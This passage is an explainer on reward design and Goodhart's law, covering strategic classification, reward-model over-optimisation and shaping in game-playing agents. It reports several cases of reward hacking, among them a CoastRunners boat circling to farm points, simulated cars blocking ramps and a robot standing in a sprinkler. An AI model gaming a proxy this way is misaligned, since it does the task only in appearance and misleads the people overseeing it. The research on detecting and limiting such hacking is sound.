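Kaddour and colleagues warn that these assumptions often can't be tested with the data. In their sprinkler example, a graph in which slippery pavements cause rain can fit the observations as well as one in which rain makes pavements slippery. Common sense rules out the first graph, but it is less help in deciding whether confidence helps agents solve problems or comes from solving them. Where feasible, designers can avoid much of this difficulty by changing the trait for randomly chosen agents.

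### When people respond to the score

The calculation with T assumed that the manager could raise the trait directly without changing skill. But when the manager offers a bonus, the agents choose how to earn it. Some may hurry their customers, while others may learn the product. Researchers in *strategic classification* study rules that score or sort people who know about the rule and change their behaviour to do better.

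*How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2018) models a person dividing a fixed amount of effort among several actions. Each action raises one or more measurable features, usually with diminishing returns. An evaluator sees the features but not the actions, and wants a scoring rule that leads people to put their effort into the right actions.

In the paper's main example, a student can study, cheat on a test, or copy homework answers from the internet. Suppose an hour of cheating adds 3 points to the test score, an hour of copying adds 3 to the homework score, and an hour of studying adds 2 to each. If only the test counts, the student does best by cheating. If the two scores count equally, the student does best by studying, which earns 4 points an hour while cheating or copying earns 3, even though studying is never the fastest way to raise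 either score alone.

Matching the marks from an hour of study would take 40 minutes of cheating and 40 minutes of copying. If an hour of study added only 1 point to each mark, 20 minutes of each would be enough, and no choice of weights could make studying worthwhile. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, in general, a simple weighted sum of the features can produce the desired effort, with suitable weights, unless people can replace that effort with a smaller amount of other effort without lowering any feature. In that case, no rule that rewards higher features will produce it.

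This result is useful for designing trait-based rewards, which are usually weighted sums. If no set of weights works, no other formula that rewards higher values of the same traits will work either, so the designer has to measure something else. For example, the manager could add a product test to the bonus, because learning the product would improve both the test score and call length, while hurrying would improve only call length.

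The model assumes that the evaluator already knows how each kind of effort affects each feature, and which kinds are worth encouraging. Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, argue that every evaluator needs such knowledge. They define a rule's *improvement* as people's average true quality after they respond to the rule, minus the average before. They say that a rule that produces no improvement encourages *gaming*.

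In their example, a software company favours job applicants who contribute to open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and change. If contributing makes people better engineers, applicants who respond by contributing more will improve. If good engineers just tend to contribute, applicants who do the same are gaming the criterion, because they look better without becoming better engineers. The company would see the same correlation between contributing and skill in both cases.

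Miller and colleagues prove that a reliable method for designing good incentives would also be a method for discovering causes. Suppose that A and B have a direct causal link, but nobody knows which causes which. A designer could use the method to look for a rule that improves B among people who can change only A. If such a rule exists, A causes B, and if none exists, B causes A. Repeating this for every linked pair would reveal the direction of every arrow in the causal graph. Observational data can't generally reveal those directions, so the method would need another source of information.

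The proof assumes that changing a cause can always improve its effect on average. Miller and colleagues say their theorems are "not hardness results per se", since experiments and background knowledge can supply what is missing. They conclude that designers who ignore causes are unlikely to succeed. Even a plausible guess about causes can be wrong. For example, they cite evidence that employers' awards for punctuality did not raise productivity.

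However, it doesn't follow that a designer should reward only causes. Miller and colleagues give an example in which practice improves ability and ability raises a test score, but the rule rewards only the score. The average improvement in ability is −c, where c describes how the effort of raising the score interacts with the effort of practising. If practising makes the score easier to raise, c is negative and ability improves. If c is zero, people raise their scores directly and ability stays the same. A school exam encourages learning when learning the subject is easier than cheating. Similarly, a bonus for short calls would encourage agents to learn the product if they found that easier than hanging up.

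### Secrecy, repeated scoring and newer results

Efthymiou, Podimata and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification*, find that trying to prevent gaming by keeping the rule vague has side effects. In their model, people who are unsure how a rule works put more effort into the features they expect to matter most and feel surest about. If agents know that the manager counts minutes but are unsure how he judges helpfulness, they will probably concentrate on the minutes.

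Efthymiou and colleagues also point out that a designer may not want to encourage every cause of a good outcome. Diet affects cholesterol, which affects the risk of heart disease. A rule that rewards low cholesterol might lead patients to take medication when their doctor would prefer them to eat better. This wouldn't be gaming, because their health would improve.

*The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment* (Góis, Hegde and colleagues, 2026) examines when a rule should use only causes. In its example, a bank predicts who will repay a loan. Income affects repayment, while education may only accompany it, because family background affects both education and repayment. Suppose that everyone above some level of income repays, whatever their background, and that every applicant who wants a loan can raise their income to that level. A threshold set there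 looks too strict at first, but applicants who fall short raise their incomes and become good borrowers, so the bank makes no mistakes once people have responded. If the bank also rewards education, some applicants may put their effort into that instead and still default.

Góis and colleagues acknowledge that those conditions are demanding. They also prove a weaker result for cases where background always matters. After people respond to a model trained on past data, its error is limited if it uses only causes of the outcome, but has no upper limit if it also uses other features. Their experimental results, mostly from simulated data, match the theory.

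Nastl and Hardt's models predicted better with every feature than with causal features alone, probably because behaviour didn't change enough to give causal features an advantage. Their 16 tasks compared different groups of people, none of whom were trying to raise a score. In their simulations, causal features gave the best predictions only after a strong shift. A trait that only accompanies success can therefore remain a good predictor through ordinary changes and then fail when people have a reason to imitate it.

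People's responses can also show a designer which traits matter. *Gaming Helps! Learning from Strategic Interactions in Natural Dynamics* (2020) studies a decision-maker who doesn't know the causes and learns them by watching how people react to successive rules. If agents shorten their calls for a bonus and solve no more problems, this suggests that short calls only accompany success, which the manager couldn't have learned from his old records. Such methods require assumptions, and *Causal Strategic Classification* (2023) notes that several of the methods apply only to numerical scores, not to pass-or-fail decisions.

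Repeated scoring may also encourage people to improve rather than game the score. According to *Multi-Level Strategic Classification* (2026), earlier work found that a single round of scoring encourages improvement only when some way of improving takes less effort than every way of gaming. With repeated rounds, in which people move up or down between levels, a designer can sometimes encourage improvement even when gaming takes less effort. One plausible reason is that an agent who learns the product still knows it next month, while one who games the score by hurrying has to hurry again on every call.

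## What happens when training pushes a useful trait to an extreme?

Rewarding a trait that does cause success can still fail if training pushes the trait far enough. Suppose the manager of the support desk runs a proper trial and finds that asking more questions before attempting a fix helps agents solve problems. Suppose also that an agent who asks q questions solves (50 + 10q − q²)% of problems. All the agents currently ask one to three questions and solve 59% to 71% of problems. Over that range, each extra question adds about 6 percentage points, and a straight line fits the records almost perfectly.

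If the manager pays for every question, agents will soon ask more than the optimal five. At ten questions they solve 50% of problems, the same as if they asked none, while the straight line would predict 113%. The manager couldn't see the bend in the curve because nobody on the desk had ever asked ten questions.

### Four variants of Goodhart's law

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, call this failure *extremal*. Selecting for a measure pushes the system into a region where the measure's old relationship with the goal no longer holds. This can happen because the designer fitted too simple a curve, as the manager did, or because the relationship itself changes beyond a certain point, as when a wind gauge reads too low in winds stronger than its design allows.

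They describe three other variants:

- *Regressional*: choosing the highest score also selects for error in the score. The agent who solved the most problems last month probably had easy customers too.
- *Causal*: the designer changes the measure in a way that doesn't affect the goal. A teacher who raises everyone's grades hasn't taught them anything.
- *Adversarial*: people with goals of their own exploit the measure. In a story about colonial India that may be a legend, the British paid for dead cobras, so people bred cobras.

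The variants often occur together. A bonus for short calls is a causal mistake if product knowledge, rather than brevity, solves problems, and an adversarial one once agents start hanging up to earn it. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects that "adversarial" is too broad to be very useful, and that the regressional variant doesn't seem to be what the original law was about. The second objection has some force, since Goodhart was describing relationships that collapse, and regressional error alone doesn't cause that.

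Suppose a proxy score U is the true value V plus noise, where V and the noise are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and the same variance. Half the variance in U comes from V, so the best guess for the true value of an option that scores u is u/2, an example of regression to the mean. If V has a standard deviation of 1 and a designer picks the highest scorer of 100 options, its proxy score will be about 3.5 on average and its true value about 1.8. Picking by true value, if that were possible, would give about 2.5. The true value is lower than the score, but a higher score still means a higher expected value however hard the designer selects, so noise of this kind alone would never be a reason to stop optimising.

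### When the errors have long tails

The u/2 result depends on the normal distribution, in which very large errors are extremely rare. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) studies other error distributions. It writes the measure as M = G + ξ, where G is the goal and ξ is the error, which it mostly assumes to be independent of G. It then keeps only the options with the highest M and examines what happens to G among them as the selection becomes stricter.

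The answer depends on the tail of the discrepancy, meaning how quickly larger errors become rarer. In a normal distribution, an error above six standard deviations is more than a million times rarer than one above three. Under a power law, doubling the size of an error divides its probability by a fixed number, such as 16, so huge errors remain a real possibility.

| Goal | Discrepancy | Effect of ever stricter selection on M |
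| --- | --- | --- |
| Normal | Normal | The goal keeps rising |
| Between 0 and 1 | Exponential | The goal rises, then stays level |
| Between 0 and 1 | Power law | The goal rises, then falls back towards its original average |
| Power law | Power law with a thinner tail | M becomes an excellent guide to the goal |
| Power law | Power law with a much thicker tail | M and the goal become negatively correlated |

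El-Mhamdi and Hoang call over-optimisation *weak* Goodhart when it is useless and *strong* Goodhart when it is harmful. The harmful case is less intuitive because the error, the gap between the measure and the goal, is independent of the goal. Suppose only options with a measure of at least 10 survive. An option with a goal of 0 then needs an error of at least 10, while one with a goal of 1 needs an error of at least 9. Under a power law, errors above a high threshold tend to exceed it by an amount proportional to the threshold. With one such law, the surviving options with a goal of 0 have an average measure of 13.3, compared with 13 for those with a goal of 1, so the worse options score higher on average. The simulated firms with long-tailed lasting luck lost their early gains in skill for much the same reason.

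As a rule of thumb for long-tailed errors, El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest keeping at least a fraction √(1/ρ² − 1) of the options, where ρ is the correlation between the measure and the goal. With a correlation of 0.9, that is about the top half. With 0.99, it is the top 14%, and keeping only the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995. Few traits of successful people have a correlation close to that. But the rule can be much stricter than necessary. In one of their examples, where the goal also followed a power law, the rule would stop selection at the top 1 in 256 options, but harm began only at about the top 1 in four million.

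The discrepancy can also depend on the goal, and then the damage may have no limit. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the average error is zero at every level of the goal, but huge errors are more common at lower levels. Strict selection then finds the worst options. Shortcuts seem to fit this description. For example, a call in which the agent hangs up is unusually bad, and a bonus for speed overrates it by an unusually large amount.

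They also simulated an algorithm that recommends content to a user. The measure underestimated how much the content would change the user's tastes, but it still had a correlation of 0.8 with the goal. Among 100,000 versions of the algorithm, the one that did best on the measure scored 986 on the goal, while the highest goal score of any version was 56,539. They present this simple model as only suggestive.

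Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption that the goal and the discrepancy are independent. When both are normal and the goal varies more than the discrepancy, the goal keeps rising under selection even if the two are correlated. In this case, which they call *benign*, the correlation between measure and goal among the selected options still shrinks to zero. A designer who finds no correlation among the very best scorers therefore shouldn't conclude that selecting them was pointless.

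Their other case pairs large errors with low values of the goal, and the goal falls to its minimum as selection continues. Here a thinner tail makes the goal fall faster. If the tail of the discrepancy falls with the cube of its size, doubling the threshold for M cuts the expected goal to a quarter, but if it falls with the fifth power, the same doubling cuts it to a sixteenth. This is one constructed example, but it shows that a designer needs to know whether large errors occur on the bad options, as well as how often they occur.

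### What a correlation leaves out

Designers rarely know the tail of the discrepancy, because their records contain few extreme cases or none. They are more likely to have a rough idea of how closely the proxy follows the true reward in ordinary behaviour. Laidlaw and colleagues build their account on this correlation, r, which they measure under the reference policy:

r = Σ (share of time) × (standardised proxy reward) × (standardised true reward)

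The sum runs over every pair of state and action. The share of time is how often the reference policy takes that action in that state, with later steps usually counting less. Standardising a reward means subtracting its average under the reference policy and dividing by its standard deviation.

An action that the performers never take has a share of zero, so it adds nothing to r. If no agent on the desk has ever hung up on a customer, r is the same whether hanging up is slightly bad or ruinous, and even a correlation of 0.99 would give the manager no information about how bad it is. Studying only the top five agents leaves more actions unmeasured, since they probably do fewer strange things than the other thirty-five.

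In the traffic simulation, where the proxy was average speed, the trained cars blocked the on-ramps. Highway traffic then moved freely, which raised the average speed, but drivers on the ramps waited indefinitely. Human drivers hardly ever stop on a ramp permanently, so this behaviour barely affected the correlation.

Laidlaw and colleagues therefore subtract a penalty from the proxy reward when the learner moves away from the reference policy. The penalty compares the two policies' *occupancy measures*, the shares of time in the formula above, and the method is called *occupancy-regularised policy optimisation*. It measures the difference by the chi-squared divergence:

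χ² = Σ (new share)² / (old share) − 1

If agents ask a follow-up question in half their calls and training raises this to 90%, χ² is 0.64. If they hang up in 1% of calls and training raises this to 50%, χ² is about 24. If they never hung up before training, any hanging up afterwards makes χ² infinite. Language-model developers more often use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which rises much more slowly for rare behaviour. It is 0.37 for the follow-up questions and only 1.6 for the hanging up.

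Developers also usually apply the penalty to the choice of action in each state, which can miss changes that build up over time. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, a policy chose actions close to the reference policy's, giving only slightly less insulin at each step, but the patient's blood sugar ended up far outside the healthy range. Comparing the policies' occupancy measures catches this because they include the states that the actions lead to.

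Laidlaw and colleagues tested the penalties in five environments. In a pandemic simulator, the proxy reward omitted the political damage from lockdowns, and in a diabetes simulator it rewarded cheap treatment. In a small grid world, a robot that waters tomatoes could stand in a sprinkler and make every plant look watered. For the chatbot, a small model of human preferences was the proxy and a larger one served as the true reward. The table gives the median true reward over five runs, and higher is better.

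| | Reference policy | Proxy, no penalty | KL penalty on actions | χ² penalty on occupancy | Trained on true reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Diabetes (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | not tested |
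| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Without a penalty, every learner ended up below the reference policy, so all five cases were reward hacking by the definition of Laidlaw and colleagues. With the occupancy penalty, all five ended up above it. (For a chatbot that gives a single reply, occupancy and action penalties are the same thing, and the small gain from χ² over KL is within the variation between runs.)

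The results somewhat overstate how well the method would work in practice, because the researchers chose the strength of each penalty by looking at the true reward, which a designer usually can't do. The penalty prevents disasters by keeping the learner close to ordinary behaviour, but this also rules out good strategies that nobody has tried. In traffic and diabetes, the learner achieved about 85% of the improvement that training on the true reward made possible, but in the pandemic simulator it achieved only 11%.

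### Preparing for the worst case

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, start from the same correlation but treat the true reward as unknown. Many true rewards would have a correlation of r with the proxy under the reference policy. They use a *max-min* method to look for the policy that does best under the reward least favourable to it.

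They prove a lower bound on how much the true reward changes. In standardised units, with P for the gain in proxy reward over the reference policy, it is:

change in true reward ≥ r × P − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − P²)

Suppose r is 0.6, so the true reward is 0.6 times the proxy plus 0.8 times a component uncorrelated with it. If the learner gains 1 on the proxy, that adds 0.6 to the true reward. In the worst case, the uncorrelated component falls by √(χ² − 1), the most that the move away from the reference policy allows.

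At χ² = 1.25 this is 0.5, so the guaranteed change is 0.6 − 0.8 × 0.5 = +0.2. At χ² = 2 it is 1, and the guaranteed change is 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2. The guaranteed change is zero at a divergence of about 1.56. The learner has the same proxy score in both cases, so the score alone isn't enough to determine whether the improvement is safe. When the bound is negative, the correlation no longer rules out a fall in the true reward, but the reward won't necessarily fall.

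The corresponding bound from Laidlaw and colleagues is slightly weaker here, at +0.18 and −0.22. Both bounds apply only to policies that do nothing the reference policy never does. For other policies, the worst-case true reward can be arbitrarily bad, so no guarantee is possible.

Liu and colleagues tested their method in the same five environments, where it had better worst-case results than the earlier method and competitive true rewards. Some of the improvement came from measuring divergence more accurately. The earlier method estimates divergence with a second neural network, which its designers had trained too little, so the learner still visited some situations that the reference policy never reached. Training the network for longer greatly reduced those visits. The worst-case scores leave out any such visits, which the researchers report separately, so they cover only the part of the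 problem that the theory can handle.

A second version of the method assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features with unknown weights, which suits most trait-based rewards. It also outputs the worst-case weights, which show the designer which features the learner is most likely to exploit. However, its advantage shrank when the true reward depended on a feature missing from the known ones. The pandemic proxy had this fault because it omitted political costs, which had a weight of 10 in the true reward, the same weight the proxy gave infections.

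Too much caution also limits performance in this approach. If the set of possible true rewards is too broad, the learner guards against implausible ones and achieves little. The designer controls the set's breadth through r, and Liu and colleagues know of no principled way to choose it. They tried several values in each environment and kept the one with the best worst-case result. The chosen values of r ranged from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for diabetes.

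### How far to push

The best-known measurements of over-optimisation come from language models. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied how far developers could train a model against a *reward model*, a program that predicts which of two answers people will prefer. Human judgements were too expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model as the truth and trained smaller proxies on its choices. They then optimised against the proxies both by reinforcement learning and by generating n answers and keeping the one with the highest proxy score (*best-of-n*).

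The gold score first rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold score for best-of-n followed:

gold score = d × (α − β × d)

Here α and β are constants that depend on the proxy. The score peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls back to its starting value at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, log d replaces the last d in the formula. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data with n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

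They interpret α as mostly reflecting regressional error and β as mostly reflecting extremal error. Normally distributed noise alone would never make the gold score fall, so the fall must have another cause. They suggest that a proxy might learn from ordinary answers that longer is better, then keep rewarding length beyond the point where it helps. They think their models were too weak for adversarial strategies and warn that the curves might not hold for stronger models.

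A KL penalty didn't improve the best gold score for a given distance from the starting policy. It had the same effect as stopping training early, although Gao and colleagues caution that this may depend on their settings. Larger proxies and more data did help, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies hardly learned anything.

Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for the effect of data, but Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) did in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They repeated the experiment with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, over ten times the size of the original, and up to 300,000 comparisons. They found that the achievable gain is roughly proportional to √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence the designer allows. The allowed divergence should therefore grow only with the logarithm of the data. Going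 from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles the logarithm, so the designer can allow about twice the divergence and expect about 41% more gain.

Newer systems often use a language model as the judge. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) found that larger judges and larger policies were both associated with higher gold scores. The evidence is thin because the paper tested only 16 combinations of models and didn't repeat runs to measure how much the results vary.

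Another option is to collect fresh judgements during training and fit a new reward model to the learner's current behaviour. Under some simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculate that the gain from dividing training into k rounds is proportional to log k, so going from one round to two helps as much as going from two to four. Retraining does not reduce regressional error. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) also describes the gains from repeated retraining as diminishing. At the support desk, retraining would mean checking whether questions still help once agents ask five of them, instead of relying on records from when they asked two.

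The survey calls this rise and fall inevitable for a broad class of methods that select among a model's answers, but *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that an imperfect proxy doesn't have to produce it. A proxy that overrates every answer by the same amount still ranks them correctly. Depending on where the errors lie, the true reward may also keep improving, decline from the start, or decline and then improve. A designer therefore can't be sure what will follow an early gain or dip.

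*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* contains a more general result, which it calls "Goldilocks' Law". A sufficiently capable agent that maximises a proxy will cause a catastrophe unless the proxy contains an astronomical amount of information about the true reward. But some proxies with very little of this information still improve on the present situation if the agent's capabilities are limited enough. A safe amount of optimisation therefore exists for such a proxy, but finding it in practice takes some measurement of the true objective, because the proxy score keeps rising after the best point has passed.

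## What happened when game-playing agents were rewarded for what good players do?

Games are a good place to test trait-based rewards because the rules determine who wins. Researchers can reward an agent for doing what good players do, then check whether it wins more often.

The most ambitious attempt was OpenAI Five, which beat the world champions at the video game Dota 2 in April 2019. In Dota 2, two teams of five players each try to destroy the other team's *ancient*, the main building in its base. Every player controls a *hero*, a character who gets stronger by collecting gold and experience. A game lasts about 45 minutes and involves about 20,000 decisions, compared with about 80 moves in a chess game, so a reward for winning gives very little information about any one decision.

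In *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2021) also rewarded actions that human players "generally agree to be good". They wrote the list of actions at the start of the project, based on their own familiarity with the game, and made only minor changes later. Experienced players have seen many losing games as well as winning ones, so such a list avoids the worst problems of studying only winners, though it could still include actions that players wrongly believe are good.

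### OpenAI Five's reward

The table shows some of the rewards. A team reward goes to all five heroes.

| Event | Reward | Recipient |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Winning the game | 5 | Team |
| Destroying a tower | 2.25 to 4.5 | Team |
| Destroying a barracks | 6 | Team |
| Gaining 1,000 gold | 6 | Hero |
| Gaining 1,000 experience | 2 | Hero |
| Recovering from no health to full health | 2 | Hero |
| Dying | −1 | Hero |
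| Killing an enemy hero | −0.6 | Hero |
| Striking the final blow on a minor unit | −0.16 | Hero |
| Each second in the wrong part of the map | −0.15 | Hero |

A single tower is worth less than a win, but over a whole game, gold, experience and buildings can add up to far more than the 5 points for winning.

Killing an enemy brings a hero gold and experience, which are each rewarded separately, and the table's −0.6 for the kill cancels part of this double reward. Similarly, the final blow on a minor unit would earn about 0.56 through gold and experience, and the −0.16 reduces this to about 0.4. Any weighted sum of overlapping traits has this double-counting problem. At the support desk, a manager who rewards both short calls and the number of calls per day rewards much the same thing twice.

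Berner and colleagues made two corrections to the totals. First, they subtracted the enemy team's average reward from each hero's reward. If one team averages 12 points and the other 10, their averages become 2 and −2. OpenAI Five learned mainly by playing against itself, and without this correction both sides could have scored well by collecting gold and leaving each other alone.

Second, they multiplied every reward except the win by 0.6^(minutes played / 10). Heroes earn rewards much faster late in the game because they are more powerful, so the learner would otherwise have concentrated on the final stages. A barracks is worth 6 points at the start, 2.2 after 20 minutes and 0.8 after 40. A win is always worth 5, so it also becomes more important relative to the other rewards as the game goes on.

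The researchers also had to decide how far teammates should share rewards. If one hero earns 10 points and the other four earn nothing, full sharing gives each hero 2. They ultimately wanted full sharing, because the team wins or loses together, but found that less sharing early in training gave each hero clearer feedback on its own skills.

The finished system won 99.4% of 7,257 games against the public. Its play was restricted in some ways, such as using only 17 of the game's 117 heroes, and fixed scripts chose which items to buy. Early in training, it tended toward large group fights rather than collecting resources, so it either won quickly or fell behind and couldn't recover. It later played more like people do, but it moved heroes around the map much more often and was more likely to use a badly injured hero in a fight. Berner and colleagues think the reward probably influenced this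 style.

### Was the detailed reward necessary?

Berner and colleagues also trained a smaller version that was rewarded only for the game's result. On their rating scale, random play scores 0, and a lead of 8.3 points means winning about 80% of games. This version reached 155, compared with about 105 for a hand-written program that could beat beginners. The version that beat the world champions reached 254, but it trained on a far larger scale, so the gap doesn't show how much the detailed reward contributed.

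The win-only agent needed much more experience to reach a given level than an agent with the detailed reward. It played the opening less well but learned to coordinate fights late in the game, perhaps because those fights are closer to the result. The researchers also gave the win-only agent a time horizon of an hour instead of three minutes, so the two agents differed in more than their rewards.

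This experiment suggests that the list of good actions mostly saved time. Nobody ran the win-only version at full scale, so we don't know whether it would eventually have matched the champion.

### Rewarding progress without rewarding loops

Extra rewards can also make an agent worse. Suppose an agent gets +1 each time it arrives at place B, because B is on the way to its goal. It can walk from A to B and back forever, collecting 50 points every 100 steps without reaching the goal. *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a lecture by Klassen (2016), cites a 1998 experiment in which researchers rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but didn't penalise it for riding away. The cyclist rode in circles of 20 to 50 metres in radius around the starting point.

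Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of extra reward that avoids this. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), its *potential*, which is higher for more promising states. When the agent moves from s to s', it receives:

F = γΦ(s') − Φ(s)

Here γ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count slightly less. Without discounting, if A has a potential of 0 and B has a potential of 1, the agent earns 1 for moving from A to B and loses 1 for going back, so walking in a loop earns nothing.

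The same cancellation happens on every path. Over three steps, the discounted total is:

(γΦ(s1) − Φ(s0)) + γ(γΦ(s2) − Φ(s1)) + γ²(γΦ(s3) − Φ(s2)) = γ³Φ(s3) − Φ(s0)

The intermediate potentials cancel in the sum, leaving only the terms for the first and last. If the potential is zero when the episode ends, the total is −Φ(s0), which depends only on where the agent started. If the episode never ends, discounting shrinks the last potential's term to zero, as long as the potentials are bounded. Every policy therefore gets the same total from the extra reward, so the best policy remains the best. Klassen notes that near-optimal policies also stay near-optimal.

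The rewards around a loop don't always add up to exactly zero. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that individual steps may have positive rewards, but no policy can raise its overall total by looping. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (2026) calculates how much an agent crossing a small grid can earn from a loop. If the agent gains reward for approaching the goal but loses none for retreating, it can earn up to about 2.0 by going back and forth between two squares. With potential-based shaping, one round of the same loop earns at most about 0.06, and repeating it forever earns no more shaping reward than any other policy gets.

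Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Unless the designer knows more about the environment, any other extra reward for moving between states, apart from rescaling the original reward, can make a worse policy optimal. A plain bonus may be harmless in a particular game, but that isn't guaranteed in general.

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that, for an agent that stores a separate value for every state, adding potential-based rewards is equivalent to starting with Φ as its first guess of those values. Experience can then correct the guess. A plain bonus changes the agent's goal, so more experience only makes the agent better at collecting the bonus.

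However, the guarantee covers which policy is best, not how easily an agent learns it. In the small grid, stepping into lava ends the episode and resets the potential to zero. Halfway to the goal, this step earns an immediate shaping reward of 0.5, while the best ordinary step earns about 0.12. The shaping rewards even out over time, but an agent that hasn't yet learned to account for later rewards may favor the lava.

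The method also limits what a designer can do with a trait. Suppose the potential is the number of passes a football team has made so far. The team earns a point for each pass but loses all those points at the final whistle, when the potential returns to zero. The reward can speed up learning if passing helps the team win, but it can't make passing worth doing for its own sake. This is useful when a designer isn't sure whether the trait matters.

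Berner and colleagues modelled OpenAI Five's reward loosely on this method but said that its guarantees "do not apply here". The rewards don't fully cancel, for at least two reasons. Heroes keep the reward for gold even if they later lose the gold, and because rewards shrink over time, regaining health later doesn't fully offset the penalty for losing it. The original guarantee was also for a single agent, as Lu, Schwartz and Givigi (2011) note, while Dota 2 has ten heroes. The system's success therefore depended on its reward suiting Dota 2.

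### The boat that never finished

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a simpler reward that failed. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, players try to finish quickly and ahead of the other boats, but they score points by hitting targets along the route. The researchers trained an agent to maximise the score because they assumed it would reflect the aim of finishing the race.

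The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly hit three targets, timing each lap to reach them just after they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the course. Its average score was about 20% higher than human players' and higher than any boat could get by completing the course normally.

People trying to win the race hit targets along the way, so in ordinary play a high score probably does indicate progress. The agent left the range of behaviour where score and progress went together, as in the extremal version of Goodhart's law. The training worked well, since the agent had found a better way to score points. If the reward had used a potential based on distance along the course, circling would have gained the agent nothing. Counting each target only once would also have removed the gain from circling, though the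 agent might then have collected the targets and stopped.

### Checkpoints in simulated football

*Google Research Football* (Kurach, Raichuk and colleagues, 2019) compared two rewards for agents playing a simulated version of the sport. The first is +1 for scoring a goal and −1 for conceding one. The second adds a *checkpoint* bonus for moving the ball towards the opponent's goal. The opponent's half is divided into ten regions by distance from the goal, and a team earns 0.1 only the first time it has the ball in each region. When the team scores, it also receives any checkpoint rewards it hasn't yet collected, so it loses no checkpoint reward by scoring from far away.

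Each agent trained against one of three built-in opponents. The table shows the average goal difference per game, so checkpoint rewards don't inflate the results. Each average covers five training runs. PPO and IMPALA adjust the policy directly, while Ape-X DQN learns the value of each action.

| Algorithm and training steps | Reward | Easy opponent | Medium opponent | Hard opponent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
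| PPO, 50 million | Goals only | 0.09 | −0.84 | −1.39 |
| PPO, 50 million | With checkpoints | 8.71 | 1.11 | −0.75 |
| IMPALA, 500 million | Goals only | 5.14 | −0.36 | −0.47 |
| IMPALA, 500 million | With checkpoints | 12.83 | 5.54 | 3.15 |
| Ape-X DQN, 500 million | Goals only | 8.16 | 2.01 | 0.27 |
| Ape-X DQN, 500 million | With checkpoints | 7.06 | 2.18 | 1.20 |

Checkpoints helped PPO and IMPALA a great deal but made little difference to Ape-X DQN, except perhaps against the hard opponent. The value of a trait-based reward can therefore depend on the learning algorithm as well as the trait. It can also depend on how long the agent has trained. After only 20 million steps, IMPALA did worse with checkpoints than without them against all three opponents.

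Song, Jiang and colleagues later found similar benefits when the learner controls several players at once (*Boosting Studies of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning on Google Research Football Environment*, 2023). In six short drills, such as corners and counterattacks, the algorithms that adjust the policy directly did better on average, and more consistently, with the checkpoint bonus. The researchers think the bonus reduces the time agents spend exploring by guiding them towards the opponent's goal.

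*When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026), a study of reward functions written by language models, distinguishes one-time bonuses from bonuses given on every step. An agent can't keep collecting a one-time bonus for reaching a milestone, though the bonus can still change which course of action looks best. A bonus on every step is riskier because the agent may prolong the task to keep collecting it. This distinction helps explain why checkpoints were safer than the boat's targets.

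The remaining distortion in the football reward is small. The checkpoints are worth at most 1 point per game, the same as one goal. Once a team scores, it has received the full checkpoint reward however it played, so only further goals can raise its total. When a team is unlikely to score, it might still take too many risks to move the ball forward.

The agents found another shortcut in an action that Kurach and colleagues had originally included for switching between players in defence. The agents used it to hand control back to the game's own program, so the researchers removed it.

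### AlphaStar and human openings

The AI company DeepMind built AlphaStar to play StarCraft II, a war game in which players gather resources, build an army and destroy the opponent's buildings. In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues first trained it to imitate humans, using 971,000 recorded games by players in the top 22%. Further training on 16,000 winning games by much stronger players raised its win rate against the game's built-in "Elite" opponent from 87% to 96%.

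AlphaStar then learned by reinforcement, with +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. In some games, it also received a reward for following a particular human strategy. The system picked a recorded human game at random and extracted its *build order*, the first 20 units and buildings the player made. The reward depended on the *edit distance* between that list and AlphaStar's own, roughly the number of changes needed to turn one list into the other. A second reward compared which units, buildings and upgrades appeared at any point in each game. Each of these two rewards was active with a probability of 25%.

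This differs from the usual trait-based reward. The support desk manager would have averaged the best players' build orders and rewarded everyone for matching the average. AlphaStar practised many different openings, and in its official games it could choose its own.

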